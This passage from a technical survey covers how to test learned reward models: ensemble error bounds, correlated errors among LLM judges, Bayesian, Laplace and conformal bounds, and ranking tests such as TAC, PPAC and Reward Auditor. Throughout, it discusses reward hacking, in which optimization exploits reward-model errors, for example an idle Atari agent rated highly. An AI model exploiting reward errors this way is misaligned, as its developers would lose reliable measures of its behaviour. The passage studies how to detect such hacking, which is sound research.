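where b̄(x) is the average of the members' constants. Regret here means the quality lost by not picking the best of the K responses. The selected response scored at least as high as the best one, so the loss is at most the difference between their errors. Expected regret is therefore at most 2√(2v ln K), and the constant drops out.

For a search over K = 32 responses, the error term in the overstatement bound is 2.17 for the correlated ensemble in the table and 1.18 for the independent one. Searching 1,024 responses instead raises both terms by only 41%, because the bound grows with the square root of ln K. The bound still holds if earlier scores guide the search, as long as the errors keep a mean of zero and the same limit on large errors regardless of the earlier responses and scores. Training can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses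 on which the reward model is less accurate.

In simulations with Gaussian errors and 120 combinations of J, ρ and K, average overstatement reached at most 56% of its bound and average regret at most 12%, so the regret bound in particular is very loose.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models from three families on school maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and an exact check of the final answer determined each one's true quality. The five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overstated the quality of the picked answer less. Still, choosing by the mean score of all five gave a correct answer for only 10.0% of the test problems, while 36.7% had at least one correct answer among the 32.

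None of the five alternatives to the plain mean, which included the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, picked correct answers reliably more often than the mean did. But the small model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test might have missed modest differences.

In an earlier experiment, four reward models had an estimated effective size of about 1.5. But each model's errors were measured against another reward model's scores, and errors in those scores may have made the four look more alike than they were.

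### Outside evidence of quality

Afrin and Shihab call an outside measurement of quality, such as a held-out reward model or a program that checks answers, an *anchor*. Suppose the anchor's value is q + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ². Subtracting it from the ensemble's mean score and removing the constants leaves ē − η, where ē is the ensemble's mean error. The estimated variance is then Var(ē) + τ². In this estimate, the anchor's noise is indistinguishable from an error that all the members share, and it doesn't change the disagreement among them.

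Two anchors can remove this excess. Subtract each from the mean score, multiply the two results, and average over many responses:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\bar{e} - \eta_1)(\bar{e} - \eta_2)] = \mathrm{Var}(\bar{e})$$

This works if the anchors' errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the ensemble's error. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as τ² went from 0 to 1. The estimate from two anchors stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

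Suitable anchors are hard to find. In one comparison, the scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, the average regret of the ensemble's picks was 4.0 when measured with one model and 7.3 with the other. If two anchors make the same mistakes, multiplying the results doesn't remove them. An answer checker and a reward model are a safer pair than two reward models, but most open-ended tasks have no answer checker.

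The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. Afrin and Shihab applied a version that allows for sampling error to 80 pairs of maths answers, one pair per problem. The estimated variances had a median of 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. The resulting limits on error and regret were no tighter than the range of the scale. They calculated that a useful guarantee would take around 100,000 pairs.

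### Correlated errors among language-model judges

Testers who can't train an ensemble often ask several general-purpose language models which response is better. Researchers who compared such answers with trusted labels in 2025 and 2026 found that the models' errors were not independent, even between models from competing companies.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

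In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, mainly on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item in that task had labels from 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same kind of measurement for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for online shopping. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several groups of judges on RewardBench.

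| Source | Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | seven families, sentence task | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | seven families, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | models and prompts, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
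| Hossain and colleagues | six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different model families helps. It helped in *SynthAVE*, where the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective size from 2.18 to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

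Differences in ability seem to matter more. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight one. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok, which was right 93.3% of the time.

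The average correlation between judges can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues show that if a few judges share a weakness that the others don't have, the average may fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. A tester who has trusted labels should also look at the correlation for each pair of judges.

Disagreement still helped identify errors in Kohli's main test. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, while the majority was right on 63.1% of the rest. By these figures, flagging every item they disagreed on would have caught about 250 of the majority's 280 errors, but it would have flagged 68% of the items.

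The other 30 or so errors are the dangerous ones, because they can't be detected from the votes. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were. At that rate, a tester who labels 30 randomly chosen unanimous items has a 94% chance of finding at least one error. With an ensemble of reward models, the best responses to label are those that every model scores highly, because optimization will produce more of them.

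## Turning reward uncertainty into bounds on performance

Disagreement within an ensemble is a warning, but it doesn't measure how badly a policy might do. Bayesian and conformal methods both use uncertainty about the reward to bound the policy's performance. Bayesian methods assume a model of how people choose and infer which rewards are plausible from their choices. Conformal methods need no such model, but they need trusted scores for some behaviour similar to the behaviour being judged.

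### Returns under a posterior over rewards

A Bayesian method starts with a prior probability P(R) for each possible reward R, and a likelihood P(D | R), the probability of the human data D if R were the true reward. Their product gives the posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The tester draws many rewards from the posterior, computes the return of one fixed policy under each, and sorts the results. If 5% of the returns lie below 12, the policy's true return is at least 12 with 95% probability, provided that the prior and the likelihood are right. An ensemble can replace the samples, but five members are too few to estimate a 5% quantile.

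Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to bound regret. They assume that a demonstrator picks action a in state s with probability proportional to

$$e^{c\,Q(s,a)}$$

where Q is the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and c measures how reliably the person picks the best action. For each sampled reward, they subtract the policy's return from the best possible return. Multiplying a reward by ten would multiply the regret by ten, so they fix the overall size of the reward's weights. They also allow for the limited number of samples. With 1,000 independent samples, the 950th smallest regret estimates the 95% quantile, and the 961st is an upper limit for it with 95% confidence.

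In 200 random gridworlds, the bound was at least as large as the true regret 98% of the time. An older bound that uses no posterior would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match this one after a single demonstration. In a driving simulator, also with one demonstration, the regret bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided other cars, 1.09 for one that ignored them and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A cruder bound, based only on how often each policy used each lane or collided, ranked the policy that avoided cars last because that policy kept to the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator did.

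However, every sampled reward requires a new search for the best policy, which takes more than ten hours for an Atari game. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues avoid this search by using ranked demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry formula, and by bounding return instead of regret. They also freeze all but the last layer of the reward network, which makes the reward a weighted sum of 64 features, w·φ(s). A policy's return is then w·Φ, where Φ is the average total of each feature over its trajectories. The tester runs the policy to measure Φ and multiplies it by every sampled w. With 12 ranked demonstrations, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop.

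In principle, this method suits a new environment because the tester can measure Φ there and keep the old samples of w. Brown and colleagues tested it only on the games the demonstrations came from. The table shows some of their results. The weak and strong policies are early and late stages of an agent trained on the true score. Predicted returns are on a different scale from game scores.

| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
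|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | weak | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| Beam Rider | strong | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | weak | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | strong | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing ranks first by mean predicted reward but last by the 5th percentile. It survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. Its predicted reward per step has a mean of about 0.001 and a 5th percentile of about −0.016, and over that many steps the small uncertainty adds up to a large uncertainty in total reward.

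In Breakout, the bound is higher for doing nothing than for the weak policy, and it is by far the lowest for the best player. Brown and colleagues suggest that the rankings didn't show whether hitting the upper rows of bricks was good, because the best demonstration had scored only 32. After they added one ranked game from the best player and one from the policy that does nothing, the 5th percentiles became 289.1 and −13.5, respectively. A tester can easily record an idle agent, but the best player was trained on the learned reward, so its game isn't available for a check before optimization.

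### Laplace approximations for language models

A language reward model has far too many weights to sample in this way. The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions that the data determine well. If g is the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights, the variance of the score is

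$$g^\top H^{-1} g$$

A score of 7 with a standard deviation of 3 has a 5th percentile of about 2.1.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied this to LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to a model for fine-tuning. They trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on labels from a much larger one, and treated the larger model's scores as the true scores. For each of 1,000 prompts, the small model then picked the response it scored highest out of up to 12,500. As the number of responses grew, the true score of its picks eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of each score's standard deviation or variance gave considerably better picks.

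Comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score for a given prompt, so part of a single score's variance may come only from the prior. To compare two responses, a tester should use the difference of their gradients, g₁ − g₂, in the formula.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar calculation for the *advantage*, a response's score minus the average for its prompt. An advantage one standard deviation from zero has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, and one two standard deviations away has a 2.3% chance. With a Gaussian over the last layer, averaging the advantage over the posterior returns the original advantage, so the uncertainty affects training only if developers penalize it or use a low quantile.

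Many recent versions treat only the last layer as uncertain. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for about 512 weights of a trained reward model, without retraining it, and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes a last-layer version in its comparison of uncertainty methods. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a reward model that forms its posterior from a few examples given with the input.

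A last-layer posterior can't represent uncertainty about a distinction that the frozen layers don't encode. A Gaussian around one solution also covers only rewards close to it. In the feeding task, if a network had learned a reward based on the signed distance between spoon and mouth, its posterior would probably have assigned little probability to a reward based on the absolute distance, although both fitted the data.

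### Rewards that fit the data equally well

*Partial identifiability* means that several rewards fit the same data equally well, however much of it there is. Suppose a robot can stay put for a reward of 0.5 or take a slippery path, which leads to place B half the time and to place C otherwise. One candidate reward gives 1 for reaching either place, and another gives 2 for B and 0 for C. Both give the path an average reward of 1, so the robot's owner would take the path under either. In a new environment where the path always leads to C, taking the path is still better under the first reward (1 against 0.5), but staying put is better under the second (0.5 against 0).

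Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the usual models of a noisy demonstrator, a complete record of the person's policy determines the reward well enough to rank all policies correctly in the same environment. They also prove that if the discount factor changes, or the effects of actions differ in even one state, the rewards that fit the record can include some that rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment. These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and a tester who knows, for instance, that the reward depends only on where the robot ends up can rule out many of those rewards.

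If two rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, they have the same likelihood, so the ratio of their Bayesian posterior probabilities stays the same as in the prior. If the prior gives the robot's two rewards equal weight, the 5th percentile for taking the path in the new environment is 0, an appropriately low bound. If the prior gives the second reward only 2%, the 5th percentile is 1, and no number of further demonstrations in the old environment will lower it. One comparison between reaching B and reaching C would help, because the answer depends on which reward is correct.

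### When the model of human choice is wrong

The likelihood is also an assumption about people, and the bound can fail if that assumption is wrong. Brown and Niekum tested this with demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. The regret bound was still highly accurate when the reliability c was set between 1 and 10. At c = 50, which is within the range that earlier work had used for experts, the bound often fell below the true regret because the method treated random actions as deliberate.

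*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a wrong value of c is harmless if the learner sees the person's exact policy and the person follows the assumed formula with a different c, because the mistake then only rescales the reward. This doesn't contradict the experiment. With a few demonstrations, too high a c also makes the posterior too narrow, and a bound depends on the posterior's width.

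Other mistakes are worse. The same paper proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can produce a large error in the learned reward. To see why, suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.99, but the person and the future agent both use 0.98. The learned reward may contain a shaping term that is harmless at 0.99. At 0.98, it splits into

$$0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \bigl[0.98\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

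The bracketed part is harmless, but the rest is a false bonus, and nothing limits the size of Φ. An error in the assumed effects of actions can cause similar damage.

Skalse and Abate's longer paper shows that a learner that assumes the exponential formula still finds a reward with the right optimal policies in the original environment, as long as the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. People who consistently prefer a worse option break this condition, and more data from them would narrow the posterior around the wrong reward.

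### Conformal intervals

*Conformal prediction* measures the errors of a finished reward directly. It requires a calibration set of inputs that the reward model has not trained on, each with a trusted score on the same scale, such as a simulator's record of how much of a task the robot completed. Comparisons alone don't supply such scores. With 19 calibration inputs and a target of 90%, the split-conformal method works as follows:

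1. Score the 19 inputs with the learned reward and compute the absolute difference from each trusted score.
2. Sort the 19 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Compute (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, rounding up if necessary, and take the 18th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new input with a learned score of 3, report the interval from 2.2 to 3.8.

The proof assumes only that the new input is *exchangeable* with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the 20 inputs is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error with probability 18/20. For 99% coverage, step 3 would require the 20th smallest of only 19 calibration errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinite.

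The 90% is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. If a tenth of the prompts are about tax, coverage could be 95% on the others and only 45% on tax. Coverage also varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points for sets of 19 errors and about 2 for sets of 199.

### Coverage after a shift

In a new environment, the inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. If only the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), the tester can give each calibration error a weight:

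$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose tax questions rise from 20% to 50% of prompts, and the calibration set contains 15 cooking questions and 4 tax questions. Each cooking question then has a weight of 0.625 and each tax question 2.5. The tester totals the weights of the calibration questions and the new question, treating the new question's error as infinite. The tester then adds the weights in order, from the smallest error to the largest, until they reach 90% of the total, and the error at that point sets the interval. For a new cooking question, the total is 20, so the weights must reach 18. If the tax errors are the four largest, the weights add up to 16.9 at the 18th error and 19.4 at the 19th, so the largest calibration error now sets the interval. For a new tax question, the weights must reach 19.7, but the calibration weights add up to only 19.4, so the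 interval is infinite.

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) sets out what this repair requires. The old inputs must cover every region where new ones occur, since otherwise the weight there is infinite. The guarantee is exact only if the weights are known, and testers usually have to estimate them, for example with a classifier that separates old inputs from new. If the two batches are the same size, an input that the classifier gives a 90% probability of being new gets a weight of 9, and one at 99% gets 99. A few such weights can dominate the result. The effective number of calibration errors is (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 12 in the cooking and tax example.

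Laghuvarapu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, and in a further version they also set aside new inputs that fall outside the range of the old ones. On predictions of molecular properties, this more than halved the gap between target and actual coverage compared with existing methods. For a learned reward, though, the inputs set aside may include the behaviour that optimization will produce.

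Weights are even harder to use for whole trajectories, because the ratios for each action multiply. If a new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions, the trajectory's weight is about 13,800. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) notes that this weighting becomes inefficient as trajectories get longer.

Without weights, the tester can still work out how far a shift could lower coverage. The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The interval missing the true score is one such event, so if it happens at most 10% of the time on old data and the distance is 0.3, it happens at most 40% of the time on new data. Guaranteed coverage therefore falls from 90% to 60%.

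In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of guarantee with actual coverage. They set conformal thresholds on GSM8K with a coverage target of 88%, then applied them to other questions. Their version subtracts a further half a percentage point because the calibration set is limited.

| Test questions | Estimated distance | Guaranteed coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
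| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The guarantee falls by 29 points from GSM8K to GPQA-Diamond, as the distance implies. Actual coverage falls by 17.5 points, less than the guarantee, but the share of misses still rises from 12% to 30%. Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features, such as response length and shared vocabulary, which may miss other differences between the distributions. The true distance may therefore be larger and the true guarantee lower. These results are evidence about coverage under shift in general, because the thresholds concerned how often a language model's sampled answers included the correct one, not the errors of a learned reward.

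Training a policy also shifts the distribution of its responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives each response a conformal interval for its reward, but the proof assumes that responses produced during training are exchangeable with the calibration set. *Range-GRPO* (2026) points out that policy updates can break this assumption, and uses weights to correct for the shift.

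### Scores selected by optimization

Since a search favours overrated responses, a guarantee for a typical response doesn't cover the one it picks. If 32 responses each have a 90% interval, about three true scores fall outside their intervals on average. Choosing by the lower end of the interval doesn't help if all the intervals have the same width, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

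The tester can instead require all the intervals to hold at once. Fayyazi and colleagues need this because their method chooses among several thresholds after seeing the data, so they divide the permitted error rate by the number of thresholds. If a total error rate of 10% is divided among 32 responses, each interval may miss only 0.31% of the time, which takes at least 319 calibration errors. For 1,024 responses, the minimum is 10,239.

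A Bayesian bound doesn't need this correction. If the prior and likelihood are right, the posterior already accounts for all the data, so the bound holds even for a policy chosen because its bound was high. That is a strong condition, because the model of human choice can easily be wrong.

Another option is to bound the average error after selection. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) rewrites a policy's average reward error as a weighted average over the reward model's training distribution. With e for the error and w for the ratio of new to old probability, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

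$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,e]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}$$

When a program keeps the highest-scoring of K responses from the old model, the average of w² is K²/(2K − 1) if no scores tie. The average error on the chosen responses is then at most 4.0 times the root-mean-square error on ordinary responses for K = 32, and at most 22.6 times for K = 1,024. Afrin and Shihab get smaller factors, 2.6 and 3.7, by assuming that large errors are rare.

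Nobody knows w before reinforcement learning produces the policy. If the policy then gives only responses of a kind that the old model produced once in a thousand attempts, the factor is at least 32.

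## Testing the reward against human rankings and altered inputs

The bounds in the previous section depend on assumptions about how people choose or how far a policy will move. When people can judge some behaviour from the new environment, a tester needs fewer assumptions because they can compare the learned reward directly with those judgements.

### How many labelled comparisons?

Suppose a reward model was right on 72% of a very large set of comparisons from its old environment. The tester collects random pairs of responses in the new one, asks people which is better, and wants to notice if accuracy has dropped to 65%. The number of comparisons this takes is

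$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

with p₀ = 0.72 and p₁ = 0.65, which comes to about 335. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size. With 335 comparisons, the tester would conclude that accuracy has fallen if the reward model gets fewer than about 67% right.

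Detecting a fall from 72% to 52% takes only about 42 comparisons, but detecting a smaller fall, to 68.5%, takes about 1,320. If the 72% is an estimate from a sample, the tester needs about 690 comparisons in each environment. The comparisons also have to be independent, so 335 pairs from 335 prompts give more information than ten pairs from each of 34 prompts.

Careless labeling further increases the number of comparisons needed. If one label in ten is wrong at random, an accuracy of 72% appears to be 67.6%, and an accuracy of 65% appears to be 62%. Telling them apart then takes about 560 comparisons.

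More labels don't help if the judges' preferences differ from those of the people who will use the system. Suppose the reward for a tax chatbot agrees with accountants 80% of the time and with ordinary customers 55% of the time. A panel of accountants will give a figure near 80% however many pairs it labels. A tester who suspects such a split has to recruit judges from each group and measure agreement separately, which takes about 335 comparisons per group.

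### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

For tasks with many steps, people can rank whole trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a person's ranking matches the order of the returns under a reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is Kendall's tau-b, a rank statistic from 1945 that allows for ties:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

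P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Five trajectories make ten pairs. If the reward agrees with the person on seven, disagrees on two and ties one that the person doesn't, TAC is

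$$\frac{7 - 2}{\sqrt{(7 + 2 + 1)(7 + 2)}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.53$$

Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 72% becomes 0.44 and 65% becomes 0.30. It improves on an accuracy test mainly because Muslimani and colleagues let people rank gambles as well as single trajectories. In their driving example, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would put these three in the same order, so TAC is 1. Now add a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order, and TAC falls to 0.67. A crash penalty of more than 90 would fix this. A tester who compares only outcomes that are certain can't find this kind of error, which starts to matter when the car moves to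 a city where crashes are more likely.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves TAC unchanged. So does potential shaping, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Over T steps, shaping changes a return by

$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

and the second term cancels when the starting points match. Muslimani and colleagues prove the result for trajectories that never end, where the first term fades away. In short clips it may not, so a harmless change to the reward can swap two clips that end in different places.

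They recommend ranking different kinds of trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small gridworld, TAC computed from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with TAC computed from 1,200. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, but the pairs share trajectories, so they provide less information than 66 independent comparisons.

### Does the score help people choose a reward?

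In that gridworld, called Hungry-Thirsty, an agent has to drink before it can eat and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions after seeing how an expert had ranked 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC and a plot of the two rankings. The "expert" was the task's own performance measure, so its rankings contained no mistakes. The study therefore shows that people can use a correct score, but not how good the score is when it comes from human rankings.

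A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a human judge. One of the researchers labelled 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match this person's preferences. All 11 saw each clip's return, and six also saw TAC. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The spread in the smaller group implies that one of the five rewards worked almost every time and the other four almost never, so one more successful reward would have doubled that group's average.

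Because tuning by hand took more than 40 adjustments per person, the same researchers also trained rewards to maximize TAC directly. TAC counts pairs, so it has no useful gradient, and their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each count with a smooth curve:

$$\text{average of } y \tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\bigr)$$

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The curve flattens when the reward is badly wrong about a pair, so training more or less gives up on that pair. The usual Bradley–Terry loss keeps pulling on it. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this left the weight on forward progress at 0.5 under the usual loss and 7.0 under Soft-TAC, and average lap times were 277.7 and 270.7 seconds. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the differences were not statistically significant. A reward trained this way will tend to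 have a high TAC on its training pairs, so a tester has to compute TAC on others.

Researchers can also rank trajectories by a true reward instead of asking a human to judge them. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this, using TAC to score learned rewards for pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and highway driving. Its 500 test trajectories come from policies being trained on the true reward. Because these policies are learning the right task, their trajectories may include little of what an agent would do under a wrong reward.

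### Ranking policies automatically

Ranking trajectories takes people's time, and easy pairs reveal little. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, get a longer ranking out of a few comparisons. They call their score the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) and compute it as follows:

1. From the preferred trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving like the policy that produced those trajectories.
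2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy step by step. Each step multiplies the probability of every action by exp(Q(s, a)/α) and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. Keep several policies from along the way. Run each of them, score the runs with the learned reward, and rank the policies by average return.
5. Compute the rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced the policies, averaged over the starting states.

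If two actions have Q values of 2 and 1, α is 1, and the first policy chooses between them at random, the next three policies pick the better action 73%, 88% and 95% of the time.

The method does not need to be given the true reward, because it assumes that a single policy, optimal under that reward, produced all the preferred trajectories. Moving towards this policy should therefore be an improvement.

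Wang and colleagues tested the method on five rewards of known quality in two tasks. In DoorKey, an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The other task, HalfCheetah, uses the two-legged runner from the retraining experiments.

| Reward | DoorKey, TAC | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, TAC | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
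| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

TAC gives the maximum score to a reward with a bonus large enough to divert the agent, while PPAC ranks all five rewards correctly. But the comparison puts TAC at a disadvantage, because every pair matched a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, and almost any sensible reward ranks such pairs correctly. TAC might also have separated the rewards if it had used a ranking of varied behaviour, as Muslimani and colleagues recommend.

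The assumption had to hold in these tests because the researchers took the preferred trajectories from agents they had trained on the true reward in the same environment. It will often fail in a new environment. People's comparisons identify the better of two attempts, but both may be bad. Demonstrations from the old environment don't help either. In the second maze of Gleave and colleagues, the old experts run into a wall, so PPAC would rank policies higher the more reliably they ran into it, and a correct reward would get a low score.

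To use PPAC in a new environment, a tester therefore needs fresh demonstrations from someone who performs the task nearly perfectly there. The tester can easily check whether the assumption is good enough by showing people a few runs from an early, a middle and a late policy and seeing whether they rank them in the same order as the method does. If the people who supplied the preferences are unrepresentative, the method's whole ranking will reflect their taste, and this check won't reveal that unless other people rank the runs.

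Even with a perfect expert, the policies can be in the wrong order, because an exact step can lower a policy's true value. Wang and colleagues state that every exact step raises it, but a small example shows otherwise. A robot can take a safe route worth 5 or try to cross a narrow bridge, where crossing is worth 10 and falling is worth −10. The expert always gets across, so Q is 10 for the bridge and 5 for the safe route. The weak policy picks a route at random and falls on 99% of its attempts to cross, so its value is −2.4. After one step with α = 10, it chooses the bridge 62% of the time and still falls on 93% of its attempts, so its value drops to −3.5. The drop occurs because Q is the value of an action if the expert takes over afterwards, but the robot keeps following the updated policy. In this example, later steps raise the value again, and a much smaller α avoids the drop by moving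 the policy almost all the way to the expert's in one step.

### Alterations that should change nothing

A tester can also alter labelled pairs from the old environment to imitate some features of the new one. If users in the new environment make more typing errors, the tester can add errors to the old prompts. These errors shouldn't change which response is better, so the old labels still apply.

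*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test with ten alterations. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five change the responses by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, formatting it with headings and lists, translating it, or both translating and reformatting it.

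For each pair, the test compares the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, measured as the Bradley–Terry probability, before and after the alteration. This detects changes that accuracy misses. If confidence falls from 95% to 55%, the reward model still scores the preferred response higher, but the difference between the two rewards has shrunk from 2.9 to 0.2.

Suppose confidence falls by 0.06 on average over 100 pairs, and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.20. The *effect size* is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, and the t statistic is this times √100, or 3. If the alteration had no systematic effect, a rise would be as likely as a fall of the same size. The test therefore randomly flips or keeps the sign of each change and recomputes t, say 999 times, to show what values chance would produce. If exactly one of the 999 values reaches 3, the p-value is (1 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.002.

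With 10,000 pairs, an effect size of 0.03 would give the same t, so Zang and colleagues also require the effect to exceed a margin that the tester chooses. They correct for the number of tests too, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if no alteration matters.

They audited 26 reward models on the chat part of RM-Bench. Translating the responses significantly lowered confidence in 22 of them, with effect sizes of up to 0.74. The models were steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which won the pairwise competition described earlier, had no significant drop under any alteration. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last, had six significant drops, so two very different methods raise doubts about it.

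A drop is evidence of a fault in the reward model only if the better response is still better after the alteration. Zang and colleagues describe the altered responses as equivalent in meaning, but in discussing their results they write that synonyms and translation change the "semantic core" of a response. A poorly chosen synonym can make a good answer wrong. The tester should have people relabel a sample of altered pairs before attributing a drop to the reward model.

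### Did the audit predict what training produced?

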